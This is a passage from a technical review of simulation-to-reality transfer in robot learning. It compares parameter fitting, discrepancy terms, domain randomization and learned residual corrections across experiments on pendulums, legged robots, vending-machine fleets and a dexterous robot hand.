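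log (probability of the data in reality / probability of the data in the model).

For the simple machine with normally distributed noise of known variance σ², the divergence at effort x is (y − θx)²/2σ². Averaging it over the measured efforts gives, up to a constant factor, the squared error that least squares minimizes. The closest member of the family therefore changes with the range of efforts, as in the table.

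The stated uncertainty can be wrong too. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a 95 per cent interval from a wrong model may contain even the best-fitting value much more or much less often than 95 per cent of the time. An engineer who randomizes a simulator over such an interval cannot be sure that the interval is wide enough or that any value in it is physically correct.

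The simple machine's simulator lacks a mechanism, but fitting has a similar effect when a simulator lacks a hidden variable. In an invented example, a motor produces 0.65x when cold and 0.45x when hot, and the simulator computes θx with no variable for temperature. If the motor is hot in a quarter of the recordings, least squares gives θ = 0.60, which is wrong at both temperatures. If the engineers record only a cold motor, they get θ = 0.65 and a perfect fit, and they cannot tell from their data that temperature matters.

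### A separate term for the discrepancy

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed fitting the simulator's error along with its parameters. Each measurement z is the sum of three terms:

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here f(x, θ) is the simulator's output, δ(x) is the discrepancy between the simulator and the real system, and ε is measurement noise. The shape of δ is unknown, so its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. The usual versions favour smooth curves, whose values at nearby points are similar. The program then estimates θ and δ together. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, describe this framework as particularly influential. Roboticists use learned corrections called residual models for the same purpose.

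For the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that with the discrepancy term δ, predictions within the measured range are correct and improve with more data. The posterior for θ also becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, though it still misses 0.65. When the measurements only go up to x = 4, adding more in that range does not improve the prediction at x = 6, and predictions get worse at higher efforts. The data contain no information about δ beyond the measured range, so its estimate returns to the prior average of zero and the prediction comes from the fitted simulator alone.

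The method cannot determine θ because every value of θ can be paired with a discrepancy that makes the total match the real output exactly. With θ = 0.65, the discrepancy is −0.65x²/(20 + x), which is the work lost to friction. With θ = 0.5, it is the real output minus 0.5x, a curve that starts positive and has no physical meaning. Both pairs predict the same measurements at every x, so the choice between them depends on the prior. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that many still consider the framework a gold standard for prediction within the measured range, but that the prior for the discrepancy can affect the estimated parameters however much data one collects.

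Better prior knowledge helps. In the slides, O'Hagan requires δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. These conditions describe a loss that is negligible at first and then grows, as friction does. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this kind, so an engineer who wants to recover it must already know roughly what the simulator lacks.

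Other methods bring in the extra knowledge differently. One defines the target as the best-fitting parameter value, which makes the answer unique, but Li and Xiong point out that this value need not be the physical one. Their own method assumes that the average discrepancy at the true parameter value is known over certain ranges of x, and uses zero if no better figure is available. In the simple machine, requiring the discrepancy to average zero over efforts from 0 to 4 would give θ = 0.575, while requiring this only over efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction is slight, would give 0.639. The method can therefore come close to the true value if the user knows where the simulator is nearly right. Li and Xiong applied it to the mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips, and report that it accurately predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far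 above those in the data. So a fit can extrapolate well from an imperfect simulator, given suitable assumptions about the error.

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs, or measuring under several operating conditions, to make it easier to tell a parameter's effect from a discrepancy. *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (2026) lets the fitted parameter vary with the inputs if the data support this. In the simple machine, θ(x) = 0.65/(1 + x/20) would reproduce the output exactly.

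All of these corrections depend on x, the recorded inputs. They suit a missing mechanism such as friction, but they cannot separate two situations with the same x. At x = 2, the motor in the invented example produces 1.3 when cold and 0.9 when hot, but δ(2) can have only one value. If the record does not include temperature, the fitted δ(2) will fall between the corrections needed for the hot and cold motor, and the remaining variation will count as noise. If the record does include temperature, δ can correct for it, but only after the engineers supply the missing feature themselves by adding it to x.

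### A pendulum that the simulator can match

In simulated tests, researchers know the true parameters and can choose what the fitted simulator gets wrong. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) begins with the favourable case, in which the simulator lacks nothing. It uses two simulators of the same pendulum, which a motor with limited torque must swing up and balance. One stands in for the real world, with a mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5. An engineer starts with a guess of 1.0 for both values and may collect runs from this simulator in which the motor applies random torques. The fitting program searches a grid of masses and lengths for the pair that best predicts the next angular velocity. The policy then trains in the other simulator, either at the fitted values or over a band around them.

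The score is the negative of the total cost over 200 steps, so values nearer zero are better. With no measurements, the policy trained at the initial guess scored −771 on the "real" pendulum. Five measured runs raised the score to about −420, ten to −344, and fifty to −337. Once the engineer had any measurements, training at the estimate alone gave the best results. Training across the widest band around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

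Without measurements, that band lay around the initial guess and did not reach the true mass. Rizvi and Tomar therefore also randomized the mass and length over the whole range from 0.3 to 3.0, which contains both true values. The resulting policy scored −749, not distinguishable from the −771 of the initial guess, so including the true values was not enough for randomization to work well. They explain that one policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one.

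Several features of the test favour measurement over randomization. Rizvi and Tomar trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that does not by itself give a policy the memory that Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires. They also acknowledge that training over a wide range may have needed more than the 75,000 steps they allowed. When they moved the true values further from the initial guess, to 2.5 and 2.0, randomization did help an engineer without measurements, though measurement still helped more.

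Even here the fit did not recover the true parameters. After fifty runs, the estimated mass and length were still 0.64 away from the true values on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Noise in the sensor readings biased the fit, and the grid limited its precision. But fifty runs, and even ten, were enough to make the simulator close enough for the policy's task.

Rizvi and Tomar advise measuring first when the simulator can match the real machine and the measurements can determine its parameters. They do not extend their conclusion to simulators that lack something the real machine has. They say that fitting mass and length cannot remove errors from friction, gear backlash, delays and contact, and they expect wide randomization to be more useful there.

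### A hopping robot with the wrong torso

Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, tested a case in which the fitted parameters could not match the truth. DROPO fits a distribution over parameters to a fixed record, the kind of method that Fickinger and colleagues later analyzed. It works as follows:

1. Set many copies of the simulator to a state from the record, each with parameters drawn from the current distribution.
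2. Carry out the recorded actions in every copy, and collect the states that result.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded next state is, given the average and spread of the simulated ones.
4. Adjust the mean and spread of each parameter so that the whole record becomes more probable.

The test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with four body parts that has to jump forward as fast as possible without falling. From a record of eight seconds of movement, DROPO recovered all four masses to three decimal places, with almost no spread, when it could adjust all of them. Tiboni and colleagues then made the torso 1 kg too light in the training simulator and kept its mass fixed. They also gave the same record to DROID, a program that in practice settles on a single value for each parameter.

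| Body part | True mass (kg) | DROPO mean (kg) | DROPO spread (kg) | DROID value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso (held fixed) | 3.534 | 2.534 | none | 2.534 |
| Part 2 | 3.927 | 4.707 | 0.667 | 4.021 |
| Part 3 | 2.714 | 3.181 | 0.206 | 3.591 |
| Part 4 | 5.089 | 4.385 | 0.826 | 4.845 |

DROPO made one part about a fifth too heavy, another about a sixth too heavy, and the third about a seventh too light. Together the three parts gained 0.54 kg, so the fit replaced about half of the missing kilogram but added it to the wrong parts. As in the simple machine, correct values for the other parameters would have reproduced the record less well, because they would have left the torso's error uncorrected.

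In three training runs, the policy trained on DROPO's distribution nevertheless almost matched one trained with the true masses. DROID's policies did much worse, although DROID estimated two of the three adjustable masses more accurately. Tiboni and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of DROPO's distribution. With the wrong torso, no single set of masses could reproduce every recorded movement, so DROPO widened its distribution to make the record more probable, and its policy trained on many slightly different robots. DROID's policy trained on one wrong robot and did well only on that robot.

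Wide randomization alone was less reliable. Tiboni and colleagues trained ten policies on ranges chosen at random, and a few worked well on the true robot. Another fitting method, BayesSim, produced spreads of about 1.5 kg, and its policies made the robot hop successfully but cautiously, and therefore slowly. This agrees with Rizvi and Tomar's finding that very wide randomization has a drawback, but it also shows that some randomization can help when the fit cannot be exact.

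The spread also depends on a user-chosen setting for how much of the mismatch DROPO treats as measurement noise. The distribution becomes too wide if the setting is too low, while too high a setting makes DROPO treat the effect of the wrong torso as noise and settle on single values, much like DROID. Tiboni and colleagues raised the setting until the simulated movements stopped getting closer to the recorded ones.

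They describe the wrong torso mass as an "unmodeled phenomenon", but the simulator had a parameter for that mass, which they had frozen at the wrong value. No state feature was missing, and when the program could change the parameter, it found the right value. The error was also constant, so it never made two situations that needed different actions look alike, and a single policy could in principle be right everywhere. A hidden variable would have been a harder test, for example a torso that gains and loses a kilogram of water during the run without the simulator tracking it.

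The experiment shows that a fitted distribution can compensate well for a constant error elsewhere in the simulator. However, the compensation is fitted to the recorded movements and may not work for others. A simulated robot with the wrong weight distribution might hop correctly but fall differently from the real one when pushed sideways, much as the straight line fitted at low effort was wrong at high effort.

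### Outcomes of actions that nobody tried

Fitting can use only the information in the recorded data. Tiboni and colleagues remark that DROPO cannot infer an object's friction from demonstrations in which the object never moves. The problem is worse when a trained policy collects the data, because the policy avoids actions that led to low reward in its simulator.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, analyze this for a business that runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. Outcomes depend on a latent variable that nobody records, such as the level of demand. The simulator has no such variable. For each state x and action a, it contains only the average outcome:

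simulated outcome(x, a) = Σ outcome(x, a, u) × share(u)

where u runs over the values of the latent variable, and share(u) is how often each value occurred in the historical data. The simulator's averages are exactly right for the period in which the engineers calibrated it. They become wrong when the shares change.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that customers want 6 drinks from a machine on a quiet day and 12 on a busy day. Each drink sold earns 1, and each unsold drink costs 1. Stocking 6 drinks earns 6 every day. Stocking 12 earns 12 on a busy day but nothing on a quiet one, because the loss on the 6 unsold drinks cancels the profit on the 6 sold. If 40 per cent of days are busy, stocking 12 earns 4.8 on average, so stocking 6 is the better choice in the simulator.

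If busy days then rise to 80 per cent, stocking 12 would earn 9.6. But the machine is still stocked with 6 drinks and sells all 6 every day, so the new data look exactly like the old. The simulator will still estimate 4.8 for stocking 12 and recommend 6, no matter how often the owner recalibrates it with these data.

Parikh and colleagues call this "lock-in". It occurs in a model that estimates each combination of state and action separately, so that an action which nobody tries keeps its old estimate. They construct a case in which the outcome of the action in use stays the same, while the outcome of an alternative improves by an amount D for every period in which the business ignores it. If the alternative becomes better at time T₀ and the business operates until time T, the loss compared with the best fixed plan is at least

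D × ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4.

Doubling the time since the crossing therefore makes this minimum loss about four times as large, and more frequent recalibration does not reduce it.

Current data are sometimes sufficient. If the owner knows what each order earns on each kind of day, they can use the outcomes of one order to infer how common each kind is, and then calculate the value of every other order. Stocking 6 drinks doesn't help with this because it earns 6 on both kinds of day. Stocking 7 earns 5 on a quiet day and 7 on a busy one. If a share p of days are busy, the average profit is 5 + 2p, so the owner can calculate p from the average. Parikh and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. To use it, the owner must already have a model with two kinds of day, and so must know that the latent variable exists and what it does.

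Trying other actions costs money. With 40 per cent busy days, stocking 7 earns 5.8 instead of 6, so the owner loses 0.2 per day to find out whether demand has changed, even if it hasn't. Parikh and colleagues prove that detecting a change that affects only the outcomes of untried actions always requires some such trials, and that limiting how much reward the trials may lose also limits the chance of detecting the change.

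They compared strategies in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, with demand that could be low, medium or high. The baseline was a policy that followed the original simulator throughout. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat it by more than a few per cent. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed in only two of the nine zones, recalibration that estimated the shares of the three demand levels did best. At most speeds of change, it beat the baseline by 12 to 18 per cent when the current data did not show the shift directly. Some recalibration could therefore still help despite lock-in, although this version was given the three demand levels and their effects on sales.

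Trying other orders was more valuable when mistakes were expensive and demand changed widely. Where the change in those two zones did not show in the outcomes of current orders, small randomized tests on some of the machines gained 72 per cent (the median over five speeds of change), compared with 51 per cent for recalibration alone. If nothing had changed, the tests reduced the original policy's value by about 2 per cent in most cases. In that situation, two strategies that experimented on all machines without a spending limit scored between 16 and 96 per cent below the original policy.

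These results come from one simulated business, and the main comparisons use expected sales instead of randomly drawn ones. In a fleet of 27 machines whose demand changed back every 256 days, the tests' advantage over recalibration fell to 2 per cent. The simulator did not help choose which test to run, since tests chosen at random did about as well in the cases with wide hidden changes. It did help decide whether to test and at what cost.

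As in the ambulance example, better data recover only part of the loss. If 80 per cent of days are busy, an owner who tries every order size learns to stock 12 drinks, and the average profit rises from 6 to 9.6. An owner who can tell in the morning whether the day will be busy stocks 12 on busy days and 6 on the others, and earns 10.8 on average.

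## Robot experiments in which the simulator had to be extended

Engineers can add a missing variable or physical law to a simulator, or they can train a neural network on recordings of the real robot to correct the simulator's errors. Robotics groups have tried both methods on real robots, and several compared the resulting policy with one from a simulator whose parameters had only been fitted or randomized.

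### Motors that overheat

The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing about 16 kg, shuts down when any of its twelve joint motors reaches about 86 °C. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) first trained a walking policy for it using both system identification and domain randomization. They fitted the simulator to the real robot with the procedure of Bjelonic and colleagues. During training, they varied the load on the robot's back from 0 to 5 kg and moved its centre of mass by up to 5 cm. The simulator lacked a hidden variable, motor temperature. They then trained a second policy using a thermal model.

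When the robot carried 5 kg across a flat floor at 1 m/s, the first policy overheated a motor after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With the second, the robot walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the limit. Without a load, on a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, the first policy lasted 111 minutes and the second 193. Each figure comes from a single run. The rooms were 2 to 4 °C cooler for the first policy, which slightly favoured it.

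No setting of inertia, friction or delay could have warned the first policy, because none of them makes a simulated motor hotter the longer it works. The thermal model does this with a heat balance. For one motor on its own, the balance is roughly

C · dT/dt = kτ² − G(T − T_air)

where T is the motor's temperature, τ its torque, k a heating coefficient, C the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree, and G how readily it loses heat to the air. Doubling the torque produces four times as much heat. The full model has thirteen such equations, for the twelve motors and the robot's body, with extra terms for friction, standby power and heat that flows between neighbouring parts. Ségas and colleagues fitted it to two recordings of more than four hours each. On 21 other recordings, some from a second robot, its average error was below 1 °C.

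Multiplying C, k and G by the same factor leaves every temperature unchanged, so temperatures alone cannot determine their values. Ségas and colleagues therefore measured electrical power as well. A fit without the power data gave a standby consumption of 18 W for the robot, but they had measured 44 W.

Even with the thermal model in place, a reward based on current temperature would have taught the policy very little, because a practice episode lasts a few seconds and an extra 10 W of heat warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. The researchers instead calculated where each temperature would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way, which is T_air + kτ²/G in the one-motor equation. The same 10 W raises this predicted temperature by about 20 °C, and the prediction changes within a single stride. The reward penalized the highest predicted temperature, and the policy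 learned to walk on straighter legs, which reduces the torque at the knees.

The second policy receives no motor temperatures, so it walks the same way whether its motors are hot or cold. This does not contradict the four-step argument, because the same gait is acceptable in both cases. Better training could correct the first policy's failure to account for heat, but that training required some measure of the harm heat does, which the original simulator lacked.

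A simpler remedy might have been enough. The simulator already calculated torque, so Ségas and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty on squared torque instead of a thermal model. For a simulated robot carrying 5 kg in air at 30 °C, they predicted that the hottest motor would settle at 80 °C under this policy, which is below the limit, compared with 72 °C under the thermal policy and 131 °C under the original one. Someone still had to know that heat was the problem before adding this penalty. Ségas and colleagues tried it only in simulation, so the comparison of 19 and 174 minutes leaves out the strongest alternative they had.

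If the best action does depend on temperature, the policy needs the temperature itself. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) adds motor temperatures to the simulated state of another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Each practice episode starts with the motors at a random temperature, up to 10 °C above the limit, and with the surrounding air between 0 and 35 °C. This is ordinary domain randomization, but it was possible only after temperature had been added to the simulator. Ségas and colleagues report that the A1 carried 3 kg for 27 minutes with this method and for 7 minutes without the thermal reward. They note that it tended to walk cautiously even when its motors were cool. A policy that receives the temperature can limit cautious walking to when the motors are hot, but it may not learn to do so in training.

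*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a second policy that adjusts the actions of the first. The reward depends on the changes in temperature that the robot's behaviour causes, since a motor cannot heat up and cool down again within one episode.

### Ground that gives way

Mainstream robot simulators treat the ground as a rigid surface that a foot cannot enter. An engineer can make this surface more or less slippery, but a simulated foot will not sink into it. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, added sand to the simulator for a humanoid robot. Earlier work on four-legged robots had modelled the upward push of the sand and added ordinary friction for sideways forces. Kamohara and colleagues use one formula for both:

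F = ∫ α |z| dS

The integral runs over the part of the foot below the surface, |z| is the depth of each small patch of the foot, and α is the resisting force per unit of area and depth. The value of α depends on the patch's orientation and direction of motion, and on a coefficient ξ for the material's density and internal friction. A patch therefore meets about twice the resistance at twice the depth, and a foot dragged sideways also meets resistance.

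Sinking is a missing mechanism, since the simulator already represented the foot's position and speed. Adding it created a parameter, ξ, that varies by material and that the robot cannot observe. In training, a "teacher" network receives the true value of ξ along with the robot's recent movements. A "student" network then learns to imitate the teacher using only those movements, and the real robot runs the student. The student can infer ξ because soft ground affects how the robot moves.

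Kamohara and colleagues compared success rates in a separate, more detailed simulation of granular material, where their policies did considerably better than the baselines. They report that the real robot walked, ran and jumped over materials including basalt, dry sand and beach sand. They acknowledge that policies trained on rigid ground with extensive randomization have also walked robustly over natural terrain, so their case for the sand model is strongest for fast movements, in which a foot strikes harder and sinks further.

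The formula is also incomplete. It measures depth from a fixed surface, so a footprint does not lower the ground for the next step. The improved simulator therefore cannot represent the ground a robot would meet when walking back over its own tracks.

### Corrections learned from recordings

Engineers can model the effects of heat and sand with known formulas. Where they have no formula, they can train a residual model, which learns from recordings how the real robot's behavior differs from the simulated robot's. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 m tall with 23 controlled joints, to help it copy athletic movements, such as kicks and jumps, from videos of people.

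1. Train a policy in the ordinary simulator, run it on the real robot, and record the robot's states and actions with onboard sensors and a motion-capture system.
2. Set the simulator to a recorded state and apply the recorded action plus a correction from a neural network.
3. Train the network to make the simulated next state match the recorded one, with a penalty for large corrections.
4. Leave the trained network in the simulator and continue training the policy there.
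5. Run the new policy on the real robot without the correction.

In symbols, the corrected simulator computes

s′ = f(s, a + g(s, a); ξ)

where g is the correction. The network has no role on the real robot, because it only imitates the ways in which that robot already differs from the simulator. For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, g learns to weaken the commands to the legs, and the policy then learns to jump with weaker legs. Gao and colleagues use this example themselves, although it describes a wrong value, which system identification could also repair.

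They compared the correction with system identification only in simulation, training in IsaacGym and treating two other simulators, IsaacSim and Genesis, as the real world. When they replayed one second of recorded actions from IsaacSim, the average position error was 80.8 mm in the uncorrected simulator, 77.6 mm with fitted parameters and 37.9 mm with the learned correction. Over a quarter of a second, all three errors were between 19 and 20 mm.

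The gap between the resulting policies was less consistent. On the hardest movements in Genesis, the average error was 186 mm for policies trained with fitted parameters and 129 mm for those trained with the correction. On movements of medium difficulty in IsaacSim, the errors were 115 and 112 mm. The fit covered the mass and balance of the robot's torso and two controller settings for each joint, using only a limited set of values. It did not include joint friction, rotor inertia or delay, which other groups have fitted successfully. A more complete fit might have closed part of the gap.

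Tests on the real robot were harder to carry out because the movements overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements, so Gao and colleagues collected 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints. The missing mechanism there is a mechanical linkage in the G1 that simulators represent poorly. The average error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a celebration that was not among the recorded movements.

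The baseline on the real robot was the policy from the first step, which had trained with some randomization but without fitted parameters. The corrected policy had also trained for longer. The results table gives one average for each movement, without the number of trials or a measure of spread. The correction probably helped, particularly since it also improved a movement absent from its training data, but these tests do not show that it worked better than fitting the simulator's parameters well would have.

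*Residual Physics Learning and System Identification for Sim-to-real Transfer of Policies* (Sontakke, Chae and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that compares the methods more directly on hardware. The robot, BALLU, has two legs and is held up by six helium balloons. Cables bend its knees, and air resistance affects it strongly because it is so light. The simulator represented the balloons' velocity but not the force of the air on them, so this is another case of a missing mechanism.

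Sontakke and colleagues first fitted eight parameters of the cables and motors. They then trained a network to apply a force of up to 1 newton in each direction at the centre of the balloons, so that the simulated robot would follow the recorded path of the real one. They trained four policies to walk forward and four to turn left:

| Training simulator | Forward distance (m) | Total path when walking (m) | Leftward distance when turning (m) |
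|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.27 | 1.24 | 0.20 |
| Randomized | 0.32 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Fitted and randomized | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Fitted, randomized and corrected | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.29 |

The policy from the fitted simulator traveled almost as far as the one with the learned force, but it curved to the left instead of walking forward. Fitting had made the legs work, but the policy still could not adjust in advance for the air.

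The comparison could have given randomization a better chance. Sontakke and colleagues randomized only the friction and the starting state. They left out the masses and the buoyancy because the policy was very sensitive to them, and they did not push the balloons with random forces, a common way to prepare a robot for effects that the simulator lacks. They also do not say how many trials each distance is based on. Still, the robot walked twice as far forward with the final policy as with the next best. Both policies had the same fitted motors and randomization, so the learned force is probably the reason.

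Where a correction enters the simulator limits which effects the correction can reproduce. The network of Gao and colleagues changes the motor commands, so it can reproduce only movements that some motor command could have caused. It could not reproduce a sideways gust that pushes a standing robot over. The balloon network applies an outside force, so it could reproduce a gust, but a single force at the centre of the balloons cannot twist them. Sontakke and colleagues expect that more complicated effects may need several forces or torques.

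A third option is to correct the next state directly, which in principle can imitate almost anything. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the replayed joint positions relative to the robot's body were off by 21.5 mm after one second in IsaacSim, slightly less than the 22.9 mm with corrected actions. But the error in the robot's position in the room was much larger, at 68.1 mm compared with 37.9 mm, and policies trained in this simulator completed only two thirds of the hardest movements in IsaacSim. Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting, with small errors that grow from one step to the next.

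All of these networks learn from particular movements. Sontakke and colleagues trained one correction for walking and another for turning, and say that this limits the use of the corrections for other tasks. A policy that continues to train in a corrected simulator may also find new movements for which the network has no data. The correction may then be wrong, as Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's straight line was outside the measured range.

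### What a correction can tell apart

A correction that depends only on the present state and action has the same limit as the discrepancy term δ. If a hidden variable makes real outcomes differ for the same state and action, the correction can only learn a value between them. Sontakke and colleagues found that their balloon robot often followed different paths when they repeated the same actions from the same state. Draughts could explain some of this variation, and so could the slow loss of helium from the balloons, an effect they left for future work.

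A correction with memory can separate these outcomes by using the motor's earlier output. In the invented example, the motor produces 1.3 when cold and 0.9 when hot. Suppose each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. One earlier measurement would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, 1.1, about 16 per cent of the time, and the average of four would do so about 2 per cent of the time. A short record is therefore enough to tell hot from cold fairly reliably, and the correction can then predict the right value for each. The network does not need temperature as an input, provided that the recordings include both hot and cold motors.

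Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used memory to simulate ANYmal, whose motors turn the joints through springs. The behavior of such a motor depends on its own speed and on the internal state of its controller, neither of which the researchers could measure. They trained a network to predict the torque from the joint's velocity and its distance from the commanded position, both at the present moment and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. Less than four minutes of recorded movement was enough to train it, because all twelve joints have the same kind of motor.

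On recordings not used in training, the network's average torque error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model in which every motor instantly produces the commanded torque. On recordings of the finished walking policies, whose movements were unlike the training data, the error rose to 0.97 for the network and 5.74 for the simple model.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained three policies by the same procedure, each with 30 randomized versions of the robot's body but a different motor model. The first policy trained with ideal motors. The second trained with the motors' actual control code and fitted physical values, after more than a week of adjusting delay, damping and friction by hand. Both fell before completing a step on the real robot. The third, trained with the learned motor model, walked for five minutes under changing joystick commands without failing. Another policy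 trained with the learned model got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions in which the researchers placed it.

The failure with ideal motors shows that randomizing the body could not compensate for missing delays and springs. The failure after a week of tuning is harder to classify because that simulator did include several sources of delay, so its errors may have been wrong values or formulas instead of missing variables. Hwangbo and colleagues saw the legs shake violently and suspected that the delays were still inaccurate.

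Later work makes a simpler repair look more promising. In 2025, Bjelonic and colleagues at the same university got an ANYmal to walk efficiently after fitting its joint parameters and delay. The hardware may have changed since 2019, but the result suggests that a better search for parameter values can succeed where a week of manual tuning did not. The 2019 policies were also more tolerant than the contrast implies, since they kept working for over three months, even after the researchers installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

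Domain randomization can handle delays, as the puck task of Peng and colleagues showed. A simulator that stores the last few commands can apply them late by any chosen amount, which makes the delay an ordinary parameter. Delay is a missing feature only in a simulator that does not store earlier commands. Still, delay is often treated as something that parameters cannot capture. In *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2024) write that domain randomization can fix only gaps that engineers can model, and they list air forces, contact effects and delayed responses among those it cannot handle, which is too strong a claim for delays.

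Ma and colleagues learn the difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, and report that this improved control of a small quadrotor by up to 30.2 per cent. Their correction depends on the current state and action, so it suits air forces that depend on the drone's current motion. It could not distinguish a full battery from a weak one unless the state included the charge or something that changes with it.

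The memory a correction needs depends on the hidden variable. A few hundredths of a second of history were enough for ANYmal's springs and controllers because their effects appear almost at once. A hot motor in the Go2 wastes more power at the same torque, but the joints probably move much as before until the robot shuts down, so a network given only their recent movements would have little warning. A record of the previous half hour would be far more informative, since the thermal model calculates the temperatures from torques, speeds and air temperature. A network could in principle learn the same calculation, but it would need hours of recordings and a much longer memory than any of these corrections has.

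The correction network for the G1 has no memory and does not receive temperatures, although heat was damaging the robots. If the motors became weaker as they warmed up, the network would have learned an average correction for cool and overheated legs. The policy receives the last few joint positions and actions, but this history would not help it in training if the corrected simulator never produced the difference between hot and cold motors.

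### Corrections and new kinds of object

These hardware experiments concern missing mechanisms and hidden physical variables. Sand comes closest to a new kind of situation, but even there the robot's task and reward stayed much the same. Adding an ambulance to a driving simulator would take more than a correction to how the car moves.

In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) work with camera images. They train a network on simulated driving to compress each image into a short code and to predict the next code after each action. They then freeze this network and use recordings from a real robot to train a small correction to its predictions. About 17 minutes of real driving was enough to train the correction for a small wheeled robot that had to follow a lane.

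Their correction depends on the current code and action. They assume that the current observation contains everything needed to predict what happens next, so they add measurements such as velocity when an image lacks them. They leave hidden variables to future research.

They also assume that the simulator and the real world share the same states, and argue that this does not restrict them in principle, because one can define a larger set that includes the states of both and treat some as states the simulator never reaches. A street with an ambulance would then be a possible state that never occurs in simulation. This argument has the same weakness as the objection that a missing feature is only a parameter set to zero. The frozen network learned its code from simulated images, so its training did not require it to keep the details that distinguish an ambulance from a van. If it gives both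 the same code, the correction cannot separate them, however many real recordings it receives.

If the code does preserve the difference and the recordings include several ambulances, the correction could learn that other cars move aside when an ambulance approaches, which would make the simulated traffic more realistic. But the method still takes its rewards from the original simulator. Lanier and colleagues consider this an advantage because they don't have to measure rewards on the real robot. This is sensible for lane following, where staying in the lane is equally good in simulation and in reality. In the ambulance example, however, the simulator gives a reward of 1 for driving on, so the policy would keep driving through traffic that had correctly pulled over.

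Ségas and colleagues had a similar problem with heat. The robot's walking changed when they put a thermal model's temperature predictions into the reward. Predicting temperatures alone would have left it walking as before.

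## Robot experiments in which randomization covered effects the simulator lacked

Some robots have worked in conditions that their simulators never contained, even though nobody used recordings to correct the simulators. A four-legged robot trained on rigid ground has crossed sand, mud and a mattress, and a robot hand has kept turning a Rubik's cube while wearing a rubber glove. Such results are the best evidence that domain randomization can make up for things a simulator lacks.

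### A robot hand that turned a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy for the five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another. A run ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. Tendons pull the real hand's joints, and its soft surfaces deform on contact, but the simulator turned the joints directly and treated every surface as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that tendons and deformable surfaces are difficult or impossible to model in a rigid-body simulator.

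They randomized friction, masses, damping, motor strength, gravity and the size of the block. They also added rough versions of several effects that the simulator lacked, including gear backlash, delayed commands and tracking markers that briefly disappear. Small random forces on the block stood in for everything else. They then trained other policies with parts of this left out, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand:

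| Training simulator | Median targets in a row | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| Without randomized physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Without the added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| None of these | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

Randomizing the existing parameters was not enough. The engineers also added missing mechanisms to the simulator, including backlash and delay, and without these the median on the robot fell from 13 targets to 2. The simulator still lacked tendons and soft contact, yet the hand succeeded, so the randomization and random forces seem to have compensated for their absence. The compensation was incomplete, since the same policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation.

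The researchers also left sensors that they could not simulate well out of the policy's inputs. The hand's fingertips contain pressure sensors whose readings depend partly on temperature and air pressure, and the simulator had no variable for either. Because the policy never received these readings, errors in simulating them could not affect its behavior.

In some of the failures, the hand got stuck because an edge of the block caught in one of the hand's screw holes, which the simulated hand did not have. A policy for turning a sphere managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because rolling objects are more sensitive to such holes, or because they did not randomize the parameters for rolling.

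Memory seems to have helped. Two policies without memory reached medians of 3.5 and 3, though the researchers tested them at different times from the main policy, and repairs changed the hand between tests. In simulation, the policy's memory after five seconds was enough to predict in 80 per cent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

### A Rubik's cube, a glove and tied fingers

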